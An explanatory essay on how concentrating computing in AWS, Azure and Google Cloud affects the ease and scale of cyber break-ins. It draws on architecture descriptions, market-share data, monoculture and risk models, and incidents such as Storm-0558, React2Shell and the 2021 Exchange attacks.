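# Concentration of computing in a few large clouds and its effect on how easily the world's systems can be penetrated

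## What large clouds are and what it means to penetrate one

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage and software over the internet from a company that owns the machines. Customers, from one-person firms to government ministries, mostly pay for what they use instead of buying servers. The three leading providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. They are the main hyperscale providers, companies that rent out computing from very large data centres worldwide. The older arrangement, in which an organisation runs its programs on servers it owns or manages itself, is called on-premises computing.

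Security researchers disagree about how concentrating computing in a few large clouds affects the world's exposure to attack. Some argue that it makes systems harder to penetrate, because large providers defend their machines better than most of their customers could. Others argue that it makes systems easier to penetrate on a large scale, because one flaw or stolen key at a provider can expose thousands of organisations at once. Much of the dispute depends on how the parts of a cloud fit together and what people mean by penetrating one.

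### One request for a mailbox

Suppose an employee of a small firm that uses Google's mail service opens a work mailbox in a browser. Google (2024) describes its infrastructure in enough detail to trace the request. The browser first reaches a front-end server, one of a limited set of machines that Google exposes to the internet. That server sets up the encrypted connection, helps filter out floods of junk traffic and passes the request to Google's internal systems.

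The next part is the identity service, which establishes who is making a request. The employee enters a username and password on its login page, and may also have to present a one-time code or a physical security key if the device is new or the location unfamiliar. After a successful login, the service sends the browser a credential, such as a cookie or a token, which the browser attaches to every later request.

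A token is a digitally signed statement that a service accepts as proof of who is asking. The identity service signs it with a signing key, a long secret number, and other services can check the signature without knowing the key. An employee can therefore type a password once and use many programs. But whoever holds the signing key can forge tokens in other people's names without their passwords, as the intruders known as Storm-0558 did in 2023 with a stolen Microsoft key.

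Google's mail program passes the credential to the identity service, which checks it and returns a short-lived ticket naming the employee. The mail program then shows this ticket to any other service it needs. The address book, for example, returns only the contacts of the person named in the ticket. Without this restriction, the mail program could request any user's contacts at any time, since it has to serve everybody. According to lecture notes from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, the ticket is short-lived to limit the damage if someone steals it.

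The mail program runs on many servers, none of which belongs to the employee's firm. Google spreads customers' data over tens of thousands of near-identical machines, with exceptions such as servers reserved for one customer's virtual machines. The storage system encrypts the messages before it writes them to disk, by default with keys that Google manages. This encryption keeps someone who steals the disk from reading the messages, but an intruder who uses the mail program with a valid ticket can read them all, because the system decrypts them as it would for the employee.

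The request did not go through the control plane, the provider's systems that create, configure and delete customers' resources. The firm had used the control plane earlier, when its administrator opened the employee's account. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* contrasts it with the data plane, which runs machines and reads and writes files. When a customer orders a new machine, the AWS control plane has to find a physical server with room, connect the machine to the network, prepare storage, generate credentials and add firewall rules. This work makes control planes more complicated than data planes and, according to AWS, statistically more likely to fail. An intruder who can issue commands to the control plane in a customer's name can copy, reconfigure or delete that customer's resources without breaking into any individual server.

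The request did not need a hypervisor either. A hypervisor is the software that creates virtual machines (VMs), simulated computers that share one physical server, and keeps them apart. Google runs its mail program directly on the system that manages its servers, and it puts more layers of isolation around riskier work, such as running code that customers supply. If the firm had rented a machine and installed its own mail program on it, it would have received a VM. On Azure, a host operating system controls the real disks and network cards and gives each VM imitations of them, under a policy that forbids any transfer of information between VMs, according to Microsoft's *Hypervisor security on the Azure fleet*. In a VM escape, code inside a VM gains access to the server beneath it. Microsoft warns that an attacker could then fully access other customers' VMs.

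### Tenants and regions

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists resource pooling as one of the five essential characteristics of a cloud. The provider serves many customers from one stock of machines, which it assigns and reassigns as demand changes. Each customer is a tenant, and tenant isolation is the set of mechanisms that keep one tenant from reading or changing what belongs to another. Microsoft (2020) describes its version as "logical isolation", in which software separates different customers' data and programs on the same physical hardware. Sharing hardware saves a lot of money, but a customer may share a server with what Microsoft calls "an arbitrary and potentially malicious user".

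In identity systems, "tenant" has a slightly narrower meaning. A Microsoft tenant is an organisation's own instance of Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Microsoft creates it automatically when the organisation signs up for a cloud subscription. An account in one tenant has no rights in another unless an administrator there grants them, for example by adding a guest. Under the rules in Microsoft's *Data protection considerations*, a token carries no permissions in a tenant that has not authorised its holder, and the system rejects requests made with it there. This separation matters because an attacker can easily become a tenant. Self-service is another characteristic on Mell and Grance's list, so an attacker can often open an account without dealing with the provider's staff and start probing from inside. A cross-tenant flaw is a fault in the provider's own systems that lets one tenant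 reach another's data or accounts.

Providers also divide their infrastructure by location. A region is a group of data centres in one part of the world, and an availability zone is a part of a region with its own power and network connections. AWS (2022) treats both as boundaries for containing faults, and distinguishes services that run within a zone, within a region or globally. AWS's *Fault tolerance and fault isolation* describes the underlying idea of building modules that act as "fault containers", so that a failure in one does not spread beyond it. The blast radius of a failure or break-in is the number of customers or systems it can reach.

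According to TechInsights' *US Hyperscalers Now Drive 15 of the World's Top 20 Datacenter Markets* (2026), 20 states or metropolitan areas hold 60 per cent of the world's hyperscale capacity, and Northern Virginia and Greater Beijing alone hold 17 per cent. This concentration matters mainly for power cuts, storms and other local disasters, because distance does little to stop an intruder whose stolen credentials work in every region.

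### Who looks after what

Under shared responsibility, the provider protects the platform and the customer protects its own accounts, settings and software. The division depends on what the customer rents. Mell and Grance distinguish three service models, which are useful to compare with on-premises servers.

| Arrangement | The provider runs | The customer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| On-premises | Nothing | Everything |
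| Infrastructure as a service (rented virtual machines) | Buildings, servers, hypervisor, most of the network | Operating system, storage, programs, sometimes a firewall |
| Platform as a service (a place to run one's own programs) | All of that, plus operating system and storage | Its programs and perhaps some settings of their environment |
| Software as a service (web mail, for instance) | All of that, plus the programs | A limited set of settings |

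Microsoft's *Azure guidance for secure isolation* states that Microsoft's responsibility for rented virtual machines ends at the hypervisor. If a customer doesn't update the operating system inside its virtual machine, nobody else will. For managed services such as file storage, AWS runs the operating system and the platform as well. In every row of the table, though, the customer decides who gets an account. If the small firm lets its employee choose a weak password, an attacker can steal the contents of the mailbox even though all of Google's systems work as designed.

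### How concentrated the market is

The usual source for market shares is Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm now part of TechInsights. Its latest figures cover the third quarter of 2026 and appear in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Spending on cloud infrastructure services was $167.7 billion, 55 per cent more than a year earlier. Amazon had 26 per cent of it, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, a combined 61 per cent. The next largest were Oracle and Alibaba at 4 per cent each and SpaceX at 3, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026).

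The combined share has changed little in three years. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put it at 61 per cent in the third quarter of 2023, 62 per cent a year later and 63 per cent in 2025. The later fall back to 61 per cent is probably due in part to newer companies that rent out AI computing, since AI-specific services now make up about a third of the market.

Press reports in 2026 have often given higher numbers, up to 68 per cent, apparently because they define the market more narrowly. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* gives the three 63 per cent of the whole market in the last quarter of 2025, but 68 per cent of public cloud services, which exclude private clouds hosted for single customers. The same distinction would explain why CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) reports 67 per cent for a quarter in which the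 individual shares in Petri's *Generative AI Fuels Cloud Market Growth as Revenue Reaches $143 Billion* add up to 63 per cent.

None of these is a share of the world's computing. Synergy counts spending on rented infrastructure, platforms and hosted private clouds. Software as a service falls outside the total, so the employee's mailbox does not figure in it, and neither does anything that organisations run on their own servers. Estimates of that last part vary with the yardstick:

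- By capacity, Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* (2026) put on-premises data centres at 32 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, down from 56 per cent in 2018. Hyperscale companies had 48 per cent. The other 20 per cent was colocation, meaning buildings where customers rent space for servers.
- By workload, meaning the jobs that organisations give their computers, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, found 44 per cent in companies' own data centres, 10 per cent in server rooms and closets, and 46 per cent with third parties. About 300 organisations answered that question, they gave rough estimates, and the survey ignores the size of each workload.
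- Also by workload, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, whom TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* cites, gave cloud and on-premises 36 per cent each for 2025.

Organisations therefore still run between about a third and a little over half of their computing on their own sites. The share they run on servers they manage themselves is higher, because many also own machines in colocation buildings. The three largest providers must hold less than 48 per cent of all data-centre capacity, because Synergy's hyperscale class also includes other companies' search, social-media, shopping and gaming operations.

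In CRN's *Data Center Market Share Face-Off*, Synergy's chief analyst said that on-premises capacity had stayed roughly constant and was now growing slightly with AI servers, while hyperscale capacity grew much faster. Most of what attackers could target in 2018 therefore still exists, and the clouds have grown alongside it.

### Penetration, outage and three measures of penetrability

Penetration means that someone gains control of a system, or takes data from it, without permission. An outage means that customers lose a service. The Microsoft 365 failure of November 2026 was an outage, not a penetration. Most outages involve no intruder. Among 85 operators in the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 56 per cent named power as the main cause of their most recent serious outage. A break-in can also cause an outage, as when a criminal gang scrambles a company's files and demands a ransom. Protecting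 against one can increase the risk of the other. A second copy of a mailbox in another region keeps mail available when the first data centre loses power, but it also gives a thief a second place to steal from.

Penetrability is how easily an attacker of given skill and means can take control of a system or obtain its data without permission. The debate often confuses three measures of it. Typical difficulty is how hard it is to break into one ordinary organisation. Blast radius is how many organisations a single break-in can reach. The yearly chance of a mass compromise is the probability that many organisations are compromised in the same year.

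Moving to a large cloud can lower each firm's risk while making it possible for one break-in to expose every firm, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 firms each run their own mail server, and each server has an independent 5 per cent chance per year of being broken into. All 1,000 firms then move to one provider that defends its systems much better. Each firm still has a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing its mail through its own mistakes, such as a weak password, and an intruder has a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of capturing the provider's core systems and with them all 1,000 mailboxes. Each firm's total yearly risk falls from 5 per cent to 1 − (0.99 × 0.995), or about 1.5 per cent.

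| Measure | 1,000 separate servers | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that a given firm loses its mail | 5% | about 1.5% |
| Most firms that one break-in can reach | 1 | 1,000 |
| Yearly chance that 100 or more firms lose their mail | less than one in a billion | about 0.5%, or once in 200 years |

Each firm is about three times safer after the move if attackers try equally hard in both cases, but a disaster that was practically impossible can now be expected every couple of centuries. A security officer who cites the first result (top row) and a regulator who cites the second (bottom row) can therefore both be right.

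The left-hand column makes separate servers look safer than they are, because real servers are not independent. If all 1,000 firms ran the same mail program, one flaw in it could open many of them within days, and the chance of a mass compromise would be far above one in a billion. The 0.5 per cent in the right-hand column is the least certain number in the table, because there is no long record of captured providers from which to estimate it. The comparison is also very sensitive to this number. At 5 per cent, moving to the provider would leave each firm slightly worse off than keeping its own server.

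## How concentration changes expected and worst-case losses

The fear that one attack could hit many organisations at once is older than the cloud. In 2002, Microsoft Windows made up 94 per cent of the client software that American consumers bought. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that this dominance endangered society because most of the world's computers had the same flaws. They called the result a monoculture, after the practice of farming a single crop, which one blight can destroy. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group and long-standing critic of Microsoft, published the paper.

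Geer and colleagues thought an attack could threaten a whole society in two ways. The attacker could capture a unique and indispensable target, such as an air traffic control computer, or the attack could spread by itself from machine to machine. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws. A spare machine can take over when another breaks at random, but it doesn't help if the worm can infect it too. To make systems more diverse, Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in government or in any critical industry.

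Part of this argument favours large clouds. Geer and colleagues believed that a country can protect its few unique targets by concentrating skilled people around them, and that the greatest danger lies at the edge of the network, among users with no security training. A small firm that moves its mail from its own server to a large cloud moves it from the edge to a place that specialists guard. But a large cloud is also a unique target, and it runs the same hypervisor and identity service for a great many customers, so it combines both dangers described in the 2003 paper.

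Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology blog, gave two reasons why popular products suffer more from viruses and worms: attackers prefer them, and an infection spreads faster when the next machine probably runs the same product. The first reason applies directly to clouds, but the second applies only if breaking into one customer's systems lets an intruder reach other customers, which tenant isolation exists to prevent.

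Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, later found flaws in its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he pointed out that the Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, updates and settings. He also thought the 2003 paper had played down the cost of diversity. One operating system that experts have locked down can be much safer than two that less expert staff look after, and two varieties provide far less diversity than the hundreds that protect South America's potato crop. His point about cost and expertise applies well to the cloud, but the Storm example is less reassuring there because providers keep their machines as alike as they can.

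### When uniform systems are safer

In 2007 the US Air Force was planning to put practically the same software on all its new desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, gathered experts to examine the security of the plan. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported the results, which depend on the type of attack:

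- A configuration attack exploits a mistake by whoever set up the computer. Uniformity helps here, because experts can prepare one configuration carefully and copy it everywhere.
- A technology attack exploits an error in the software itself. Uniformity hurts, because an attack that works on one machine works on all of them.
- A trust attack starts from one captured machine and exploits the trust that its neighbours place in it. Diversity hurts, because the attacker can choose the weakest of many different machines as an entry point.

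The experts supported the Air Force's plan because they believed configuration attacks were the easiest and therefore the most common. They expected attackers to turn to technology attacks once the easy openings had gone. To prepare for this, they recommended automated diversity, in which a program randomly rearranges each computer's memory so that an attack written for one machine merely crashes another. This defence works only with some probability, and a crash is still a loss of service. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) also concludes that a monoculture with automated diversity is a sensible defence.

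The recommendation depends on how common each type of attack is, and the workshop had no figures. Seven years later, Birman (2014) applied the same three types to clouds in the lecture *Dangers of Consolidation*, and still answered "nobody knows!" to the question of how many attacks exploit configuration mistakes. The case for uniformity is also weaker for a cloud than for the Air Force's desktops, because cloud customers still choose many of their own settings. Schneider also warned in 2008 that capturing a hypervisor is a "high-payoff compromise".

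### Threat, vulnerability and impact

Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020), in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, extended the 2003 argument from operating systems to cloud providers, websites and other large services. They treat an organisation's risk as the product of threat (the chance that somebody attacks it), vulnerability (the chance that the attack succeeds) and impact (the resulting damage). They argue that concentration affects all three.

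They measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and they call a market very concentrated above 2,500. Cloud infrastructure scores only about 1,400 using market shares for the third quarter of 2026. The index probably understates the danger, because it measures revenue. It would give two equally large providers the same weight even if one ran a single worldwide identity service and the other ran a separate one in each region.

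Geer, Jardine and Leverett argue that concentration affects threat mainly by redistributing attacks, because attackers go where the reward is greatest. They cite a game-theoretic model in which malware writers ignore the Mac until it has about a sixth of the market, even though it is as vulnerable as Windows. Small organisations that stay outside the large services may therefore benefit.

The paper accepts that large services often defend better, but calculates how repeated attacks can wear away this advantage. If a provider stops each attack with probability 99.9 per cent, and attacks are independent, it stops all of *n* attacks with probability 0.999ⁿ. This is 63 per cent after 459 attacks and below 1 per cent after about 4,600. Suppose a small firm with its own server has a 75 per cent chance of stopping each attack and faces one attack in the period. The firm is safer with the provider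 only if the provider faces no more than 287 attacks in that period, because 0.999²⁸⁷ is about 0.75. If the small firm faces two attacks, the limit rises to 575. If nobody attacks the small firm, it gains nothing by moving.

These numbers illustrate a mechanism but are poor estimates of real risk. The paper reports that the US Department of Defense receives 36 million suspicious emails a day. If it stopped 99.9 per cent of them, 36,000 would still succeed daily. Large defenders survive because a successful email is only the first of several steps in an attack. The paper acknowledges this and notes that layers favour the defender, since three independent barriers that each stop 99 per cent of attacks let through only one in a million. Its calculation also treats every successful attack on the provider as an attack on all its customers, whereas many intruders want only one customer's account.

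They also cite a survey of 300 enterprises by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute. Companies with more than 5,000 employees took 47 days longer than companies with up to 500 to repair half of the known flaws that nobody was yet exploiting, and 157 days longer to repair three quarters. This is weak evidence against clouds because the survey compares large and small organisations that maintain their own systems, and a large company that moves to a provider hands over part of that work.

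The section on impact uses two incidents. In 2016 a flood of junk traffic disabled Dyn, a company that many others used to translate web addresses into numerical ones, and disrupted 69 companies, including Netflix and Twitter. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread among unpatched Windows machines and hit about 200,000 devices in more than a hundred countries. Neither was a break-in at a shared host, and WannaCry shows that widely used software can lead to a mass compromise without any shared servers.

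A study by RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute found that the median security incident costs $77,200 when it affects a single organisation and $999,500, or 13 times as much, when it spreads to others. Incidents that spread affect on average about eight organisations beyond the one where they begin, so the cost per victim is only about 1.4 times higher. The gap in total cost is wider among the most expensive 5 per cent of incidents, where costs start at $16 million for a single organisation and $417 million for several.

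Geer, Jardine and Leverett recommend better measurement of cyber risk. They also want more diverse systems and suppliers, through government purchasing rules or, at the extreme, antitrust law. They think insurers should consider market concentration when they set prices and charge dominant firms more, and that some critical infrastructure should stay disconnected from other networks altogether.

### Ten thousand organisations

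A larger version of the earlier example of 1,000 firms shows that the measured effect of concentration depends heavily on how one counts harm. Suppose 10,000 organisations run their own servers, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of a breach per year. On average, 500 suffer a breach each year.

Suppose that all 10,000 move to one cloud. Each customer's yearly chance of a breach through its own mistakes falls to 2 per cent, but each year there is also a 1 per cent chance that an intruder breaks into the provider itself and reaches everyone. In 99 years out of 100, about 200 organisations suffer a breach, and in the remaining year all 10,000 do. The average is 0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 10,000, or 298 a year, which is clearly lower than before the move. It stays lower until the provider's yearly risk passes about 3.1 per cent.

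Ten thousand breaches in one year would probably do more harm than 100 a year for a century, even though the average over the century is the same, because there are only so many specialists to repair the damage, and a hospital cannot send its patients to a neighbour that has lost its records too. A simple way to model this is to assume that harm grows with the square of the number of organisations breached in the same year.

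| Arrangement | Average breaches per year | Average of the squared number |
|---|---|---|
| Separate servers | 500 | about 250,000 |
| One cloud, provider breach reaches everyone | 298 | about 1,040,000 |
| One cloud, provider breach reaches a tenth of customers | 210 | about 54,000 |

By this measure a single cloud is about four times worse than separate servers. To match them, the provider would have to keep its yearly risk of a break-in below about 0.2 per cent, or one in nearly 500 years. If the provider divides its systems into separate compartments so that a breach reaches only a tenth of customers, the result reverses again and the cloud does almost five times better. With the provider's risk at 1 per cent, the cloud does better as long as a breach reaches less than about 45 per cent of customers.

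The square is an arbitrary choice, and there is little evidence of how fast harm really grows. The RiskRecon and Cyentia figures give a rough hint. If an incident with nine victims costs 13 times as much as an incident with one, harm grows with the number of victims raised to the power of about 1.2. The thresholds for the most expensive 5 per cent of incidents differ by a factor of 26, which implies a power of about 1.5. In the example, a single cloud that exposes everyone is better than separate servers at a power of 1.2 and worse above about 1.4. The available data therefore don't show which is better, and they come from incidents with a handful of victims, not thousands.

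### Models from finance and insurance

*Cloud outsourcing and financial stability risks* (Asensio, Bouveret and Harris, 2021), written for the European Securities and Markets Authority, models simultaneous outages among clearing members, the firms that deal directly with the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers. In each hour, a working firm has a fixed chance of an outage, and a firm in an outage has a fixed chance of recovery. If a cloud provider fails, all its customers fail with it. The paper uses outages at ten clearing houses to estimate the chances for separate firms, and Google Cloud's records for 2016 to 2020 to estimate those for providers.

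| | Firms' own systems | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per hour of a new outage | 0.18% | 0.056% |
| Chance per hour that an outage ends | 78% | 24% |
| Resulting share of time in outage | about 0.23% | about 0.23% |

On these figures the provider fails about a third as often but takes three times as long to recover, so a firm loses roughly 20 hours a year either way. With a shared provider, however, firms lose those hours at the same time. Three given firms with separate systems are all out in the same hour with probability 0.0023³, about 12 in a billion, while three customers of the same provider are all out 0.23 per cent of the time. In the study, a systemic event meant several clearing members being out together for two hours, and such events were about a thousand times more likely with cloud outsourcing. The study's conclusion was that providers must be much more resilient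 than individual firms before outsourcing makes the financial system safer.

Adding a second provider that takes over instantly brought the risk back to about what it was without the cloud. However, a firm that gains from moving to the cloud may not find this backup worth paying for, since most of the benefit goes to the rest of the system. Asensio and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators may need to require the backup. It helps less if the two providers share a weakness and fail together.

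Their other main result is that doubling the speed of recovery helps far more than halving the number of outages, if only outages of eight hours or more do serious damage. Raising the chance of recovery per hour from 24 to 48 per cent cuts the share of outages that last into an eighth hour from about one in seven to about one in a hundred. This result does not carry over to theft, because restoring service quickly does not recover data that an intruder has already copied.

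Asensio and colleagues cite estimates by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, of the losses from a long cloud outage. In 2017 Lloyd's estimated that an outage of half a day to three days would cause losses of $4 billion to $53 billion. In 2018 it estimated that the largest US firms would lose about $10 billion if the top three providers were out for three to six days. Lloyd's gave no probability for these outages. When it made the estimates, on-premises data centres still held more than half of the world's capacity.

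Insurers face the same problem as the regulators. If the 10,000 organisations in the example ran separate servers, a company insuring them all against breaches would almost never receive more than 600 claims in a year. If they shared one cloud, it would usually receive about 200 and occasionally 10,000. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) models this contrast for outages with a standard regime, in which interruptions hit policyholders independently, and a stressed regime, in which one provider fails and all its customers claim at once.

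A firm's loss from a cloud outage can be calculated from the length of the outage, the time the firm takes to start a backup plan and the time it needs to return to normal. The calculation starts from a rule of thumb in the 2018 Lloyd's report, that each lost day costs a firm 1/365 of its annual turnover. A firm with a turnover of €36.5 million that depends entirely on one provider would therefore lose €100,000 a day. If the provider is out for four days and the firm then recovers steadily over two more, it loses €500,000. If a backup plan restores 60 per cent of its business after the first day, the loss falls to €260,000.

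Lopez and Nkameni propose that insurers balance their customers among cloud providers, much as flood and storm insurers avoid covering too many buildings in one place. In the 10,000-organisation example, dividing the organisations evenly among three providers, each with an independent 1 per cent risk, leaves the average at 298 breaches but cuts the squared measure from 1,040,000 to about 406,000. That is still worse than separate servers. With ten providers it falls to about 184,000, which is better than separate servers. Dividing one provider into ten well-separated compartments would lower it further, to 54,000, if a break-in never reached more than one of them. The stressed regime leaves out such compartments, so it is close to the worst case.

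### Are separate servers really independent?

All the comparisons above assume that breaches or outages of separate systems are independent. Asensio and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption makes the cloud look worse than it is, because it leads the model to underestimate systemic risk without the cloud. WannaCry is a counterexample, since its victims ran their own machines but were infected within the same few days. Buying different software doesn't guarantee independence either. In his 2014 lecture, Birman mentioned research that found shared bugs in programs written separately by different teams.

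Suppose that the example includes, besides the usual 5 per cent risk, a 10 per cent chance each year that someone exploits a flaw in widely used server software and breaks into a quarter of the 10,000 organisations. The average number of breaches rises from 500 to about 740, and the squared measure rises to about 1,050,000. Separate servers then do as badly as the single cloud on the squared measure and much worse on the average.

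It is doubtful that a shared flaw often lets attackers into a quarter of all servers. Schneier's figure for the Storm worm suggests a reach of 1 per cent or less, which would barely change the results. But Storm's possible victims differed widely in their networks, settings and antivirus programs, while the owners of a particular type of mail server have much more in common. A fair comparison would set a provider breach against the worst realistic flaw in the products organisations would otherwise run themselves, and would need data on how many organisations fix such a flaw before an attacker arrives.

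### Attackers follow the prize

The example also assumes that attackers try no harder once 10,000 organisations share one provider. Suppose the provider's 1 per cent yearly risk reflects the effort attackers made when it had few customers. If they now make *k* times as much effort, and each of the *k* equal shares has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the yearly risk becomes 1 − 0.99ᵏ. Slightly more than three times the effort raises the risk above 3.1 per cent, at which point the cloud does worse even on average. Attackers have reason to make that effort, because the potential gain from a break-in has grown by far more than threefold.

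*Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience* (2019), written by engineers for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, explains that when each copy of a program differs, one generic flaw no longer opens them all, and an attacker has to study or plant a specific variant for each target. Organisations that run their own servers get this protection only if their software differs. If they all run the same product, an attacker can use the same flaw against all of them, just as with a cloud.

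Defenders can respond to a larger prize too. *Efficient Cyber Risk* (Brolley, Cimon and Riordan, 2020) models this for financial platforms. A client decides what to entrust to each platform and what fee to pay, each platform decides how much to spend on security, and a hacker then decides how much effort to make. The hacker succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−a/S), where *a* is the hacker's effort and *S* is the platform's security. Since the hacker stops when more effort isn't worth it, the chance of a breach is 1 − S/P, where *P* is the value of what the hacker could steal. If *S* is at least as large as *P*, the hacker makes no effort. If the prize doubles and the platform doubles its security, the chance of a breach stays the same.

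Concentration therefore raises the risk only if security spending fails to keep up with what a hacker stands to gain. In the model, a single platform always invests more in security than two competing platforms combined, and in large markets it is breached less often. For a very large market with two equally good platforms, the formulas imply that the yearly chance of a breach approaches two thirds for each, compared with one half for a single platform. These figures are not estimates of real risk, partly because the model leaves out the threat of arrest. Brolley and colleagues predict that large monopolies are breached less often, but they do not test this against breach records.

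The clients in the model still prefer two platforms, because competition lowers the fees and they lose only half of their assets if one platform is breached. The model squares the client's loss at each platform separately. If a total loss counts as 1, the expected harm is 1/2 with one platform and 2 × 2/3 × (1/2)², or 1/3, with two. If the total loss is squared instead, as in the 10,000-organisation example, the expected harm with two platforms is 5/9, slightly worse than with one, because both are breached in 4/9 of cases. The benefit of splitting assets thus depends on whether harm grows with the size of each breach or with the total loss, and on how often both platforms are breached.

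Brolley and colleagues conclude that governments should be wary of security arguments for consolidation. They recommend requiring competing platforms to spend a minimum amount on security, which in their model protects clients about as well as a monopoly does, at a lower price. Platforms in the model have a weak incentive to prevent theft, because a breached platform loses only its fee while the client loses the assets.

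## Why large providers can defend better, and what they leave to customers

The example of 10,000 organisations assumed that moving to a large cloud cuts the yearly risk of a breach through an organisation's own mistakes from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. Nobody seems to have measured that reduction directly. The case for it rests on the advantages of size, some of which are much easier to check than others.

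### Costs that don't grow with the number of customers

Intruders work at night and at weekends, so somebody has to watch a computer system all the time. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, even before allowing for holidays and sickness. Few firms of 50 people will pay for that. A provider with a million customers needs a larger security team than one with a thousand, but nowhere near a thousand times larger. AWS sold $46 billion of cloud services in the third quarter of 2026, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). Even one per cent of that would be $460 million for security.

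Writing a patch or designing a safer login page also takes about the same effort however many people benefit. But this saves work only on what all customers have in common. Somebody who knows the customer has to check whether a former employee still has an account, or whether a particular database ought to be visible on the internet, and that takes about as much work for the millionth customer as for the first. Under shared responsibility, providers take on roughly the work that needs less effort per customer at scale, and leave most of the rest to customers.

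Spending is poor evidence of safety. Microsoft announced in September 2024 that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on its security, but this was after it had failed to protect one of its own signing keys. Better evidence would be a fall in losses among organisations that moved to a cloud, relative to organisations of the same size and industry that didn't. Insurers come closest to having such data.

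### One team that patches everything

When organisations run software on their own servers, each has to install the fixes that the software's maker publishes. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. A cloud provider can repair its own servers before the flaw becomes public. In August 2026 the security firm Act told AWS about a flaw in Athena, an AWS service for searching stored data, that showed customers the text of other customers' queries. AWS fixed it worldwide in four days, and customers didn't have to do anything.

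Software that customers maintain themselves has a much worse record. In December 2025 the developers of React Server Components, which many websites use to build their pages, disclosed a flaw, now known as React2Shell, that lets an outsider run commands on the server without logging in. Criminals were using it to install cryptocurrency miners within about 48 hours, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026). Eleven months later the same flaw still let attackers into more than 19,000 servers in ten days, according to TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*. Renting a virtual machine would not have protected the owners, because the provider does not patch software running above the hypervisor. Google Cloud's report also mentions an Iranian espionage group that broke into an organisation in the second half of 2025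 through an Exchange flaw from 2020.

The natural way to test fleet-wide patching is to compare how long a provider takes to repair its last server after learning of a flaw with how long customers take. Providers rarely publish their times. Until June 2024 Microsoft did not usually assign public identifiers to flaws in its cloud services if customers had nothing to install, so outsiders could not count them. Four days for Athena is impressive, but it is one case, and its discoverer had good reason to publicise it.

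### Hardware, watchers and shared attack data

Large providers buy enough servers to justify designing their own hardware. Google fits its machines with a security chip called Titan, which gives each machine an identity and helps check that it starts only approved software. AWS built the Nitro system, which moves much of the hypervisor's work onto separate cards. AWS says its employees have no way to log in to a Nitro server or read a customer's memory on it. Small firms can't commission their own chips, so few besides the large providers have this advantage.

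In 2023 the consultancy NCC Group reviewed Nitro's design and found no gap that would undermine the claim. But AWS commissioned the review, and a design review is weaker evidence than a long, well-paid attempt to break the finished product. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that when one provider supplies both the infrastructure and the security controls, customers still need their own ways to test whether the controls work.

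Specialist staff should notice intruders sooner than ordinary organisations, which often miss them. The victim was the first to detect something wrong in only 52 per cent of the intrusions that the incident-response firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. In the rest, word came from outside. Google Cloud describes intruders with links to a Chinese group who stayed on victims' VMware management servers for at least 18 months. Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, told Observer that AWS uses AI to detect and respond to threats "far, far more quickly" than people could alone, but the interview contains no figures. Large providers can also miss intrusions. Microsoft learned of the 2023 theft of its signing key from a customer, the US State Department.

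A provider also sees attacks on many customers at once and can use what it learns from one to protect the others. Amazon runs a worldwide network of decoy systems called MadPot. In October 2026 criminals used AI agents to steal API keys, which programs use as passwords with one another, from poorly protected AI applications. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that some of the agents attached their own working memory to requests they sent to Amazon's decoys. Amazon's investigators could then read the campaign's records, which named hundreds of targets, and they notified AWS customers who might be among them.

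A single company would have seen a few odd requests and probably ignored them. The thieves still had about a month, from 3 October until Amazon disrupted the campaign on 5 November. To judge whether MadPot prevents many thefts or mostly helps Amazon explain them afterwards, an outsider would need to know how many customers Amazon warns before they lose anything and how many it warns after.

### The same product in hosted and self-run form

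Two attacks on Microsoft products offer something close to an experiment, because Microsoft sold the same product both ways.

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft released emergency fixes for four flaws in Exchange Server, the mail program that organisations install on their own machines. A Chinese group that Microsoft calls Hafnium was already exploiting them. One flaw let an outsider send requests that the server treated as its own, and others let the outsider write files anywhere on its disk. Together they let an intruder plant a web shell, a hidden page that carries out commands from whoever knows its address. Microsoft said the flaws did not affect Exchange Online, the version it hosts.

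The number of victims depends on what one counts. The British government said in July 2021 that the attacks had affected more than a quarter of a million servers worldwide, a figure that probably includes many that attackers probed or could have entered. By 10 March that year, the security firm ESET had found web shells on more than 5,000 servers in over 115 countries, but it could see only the machines that ran its own products.

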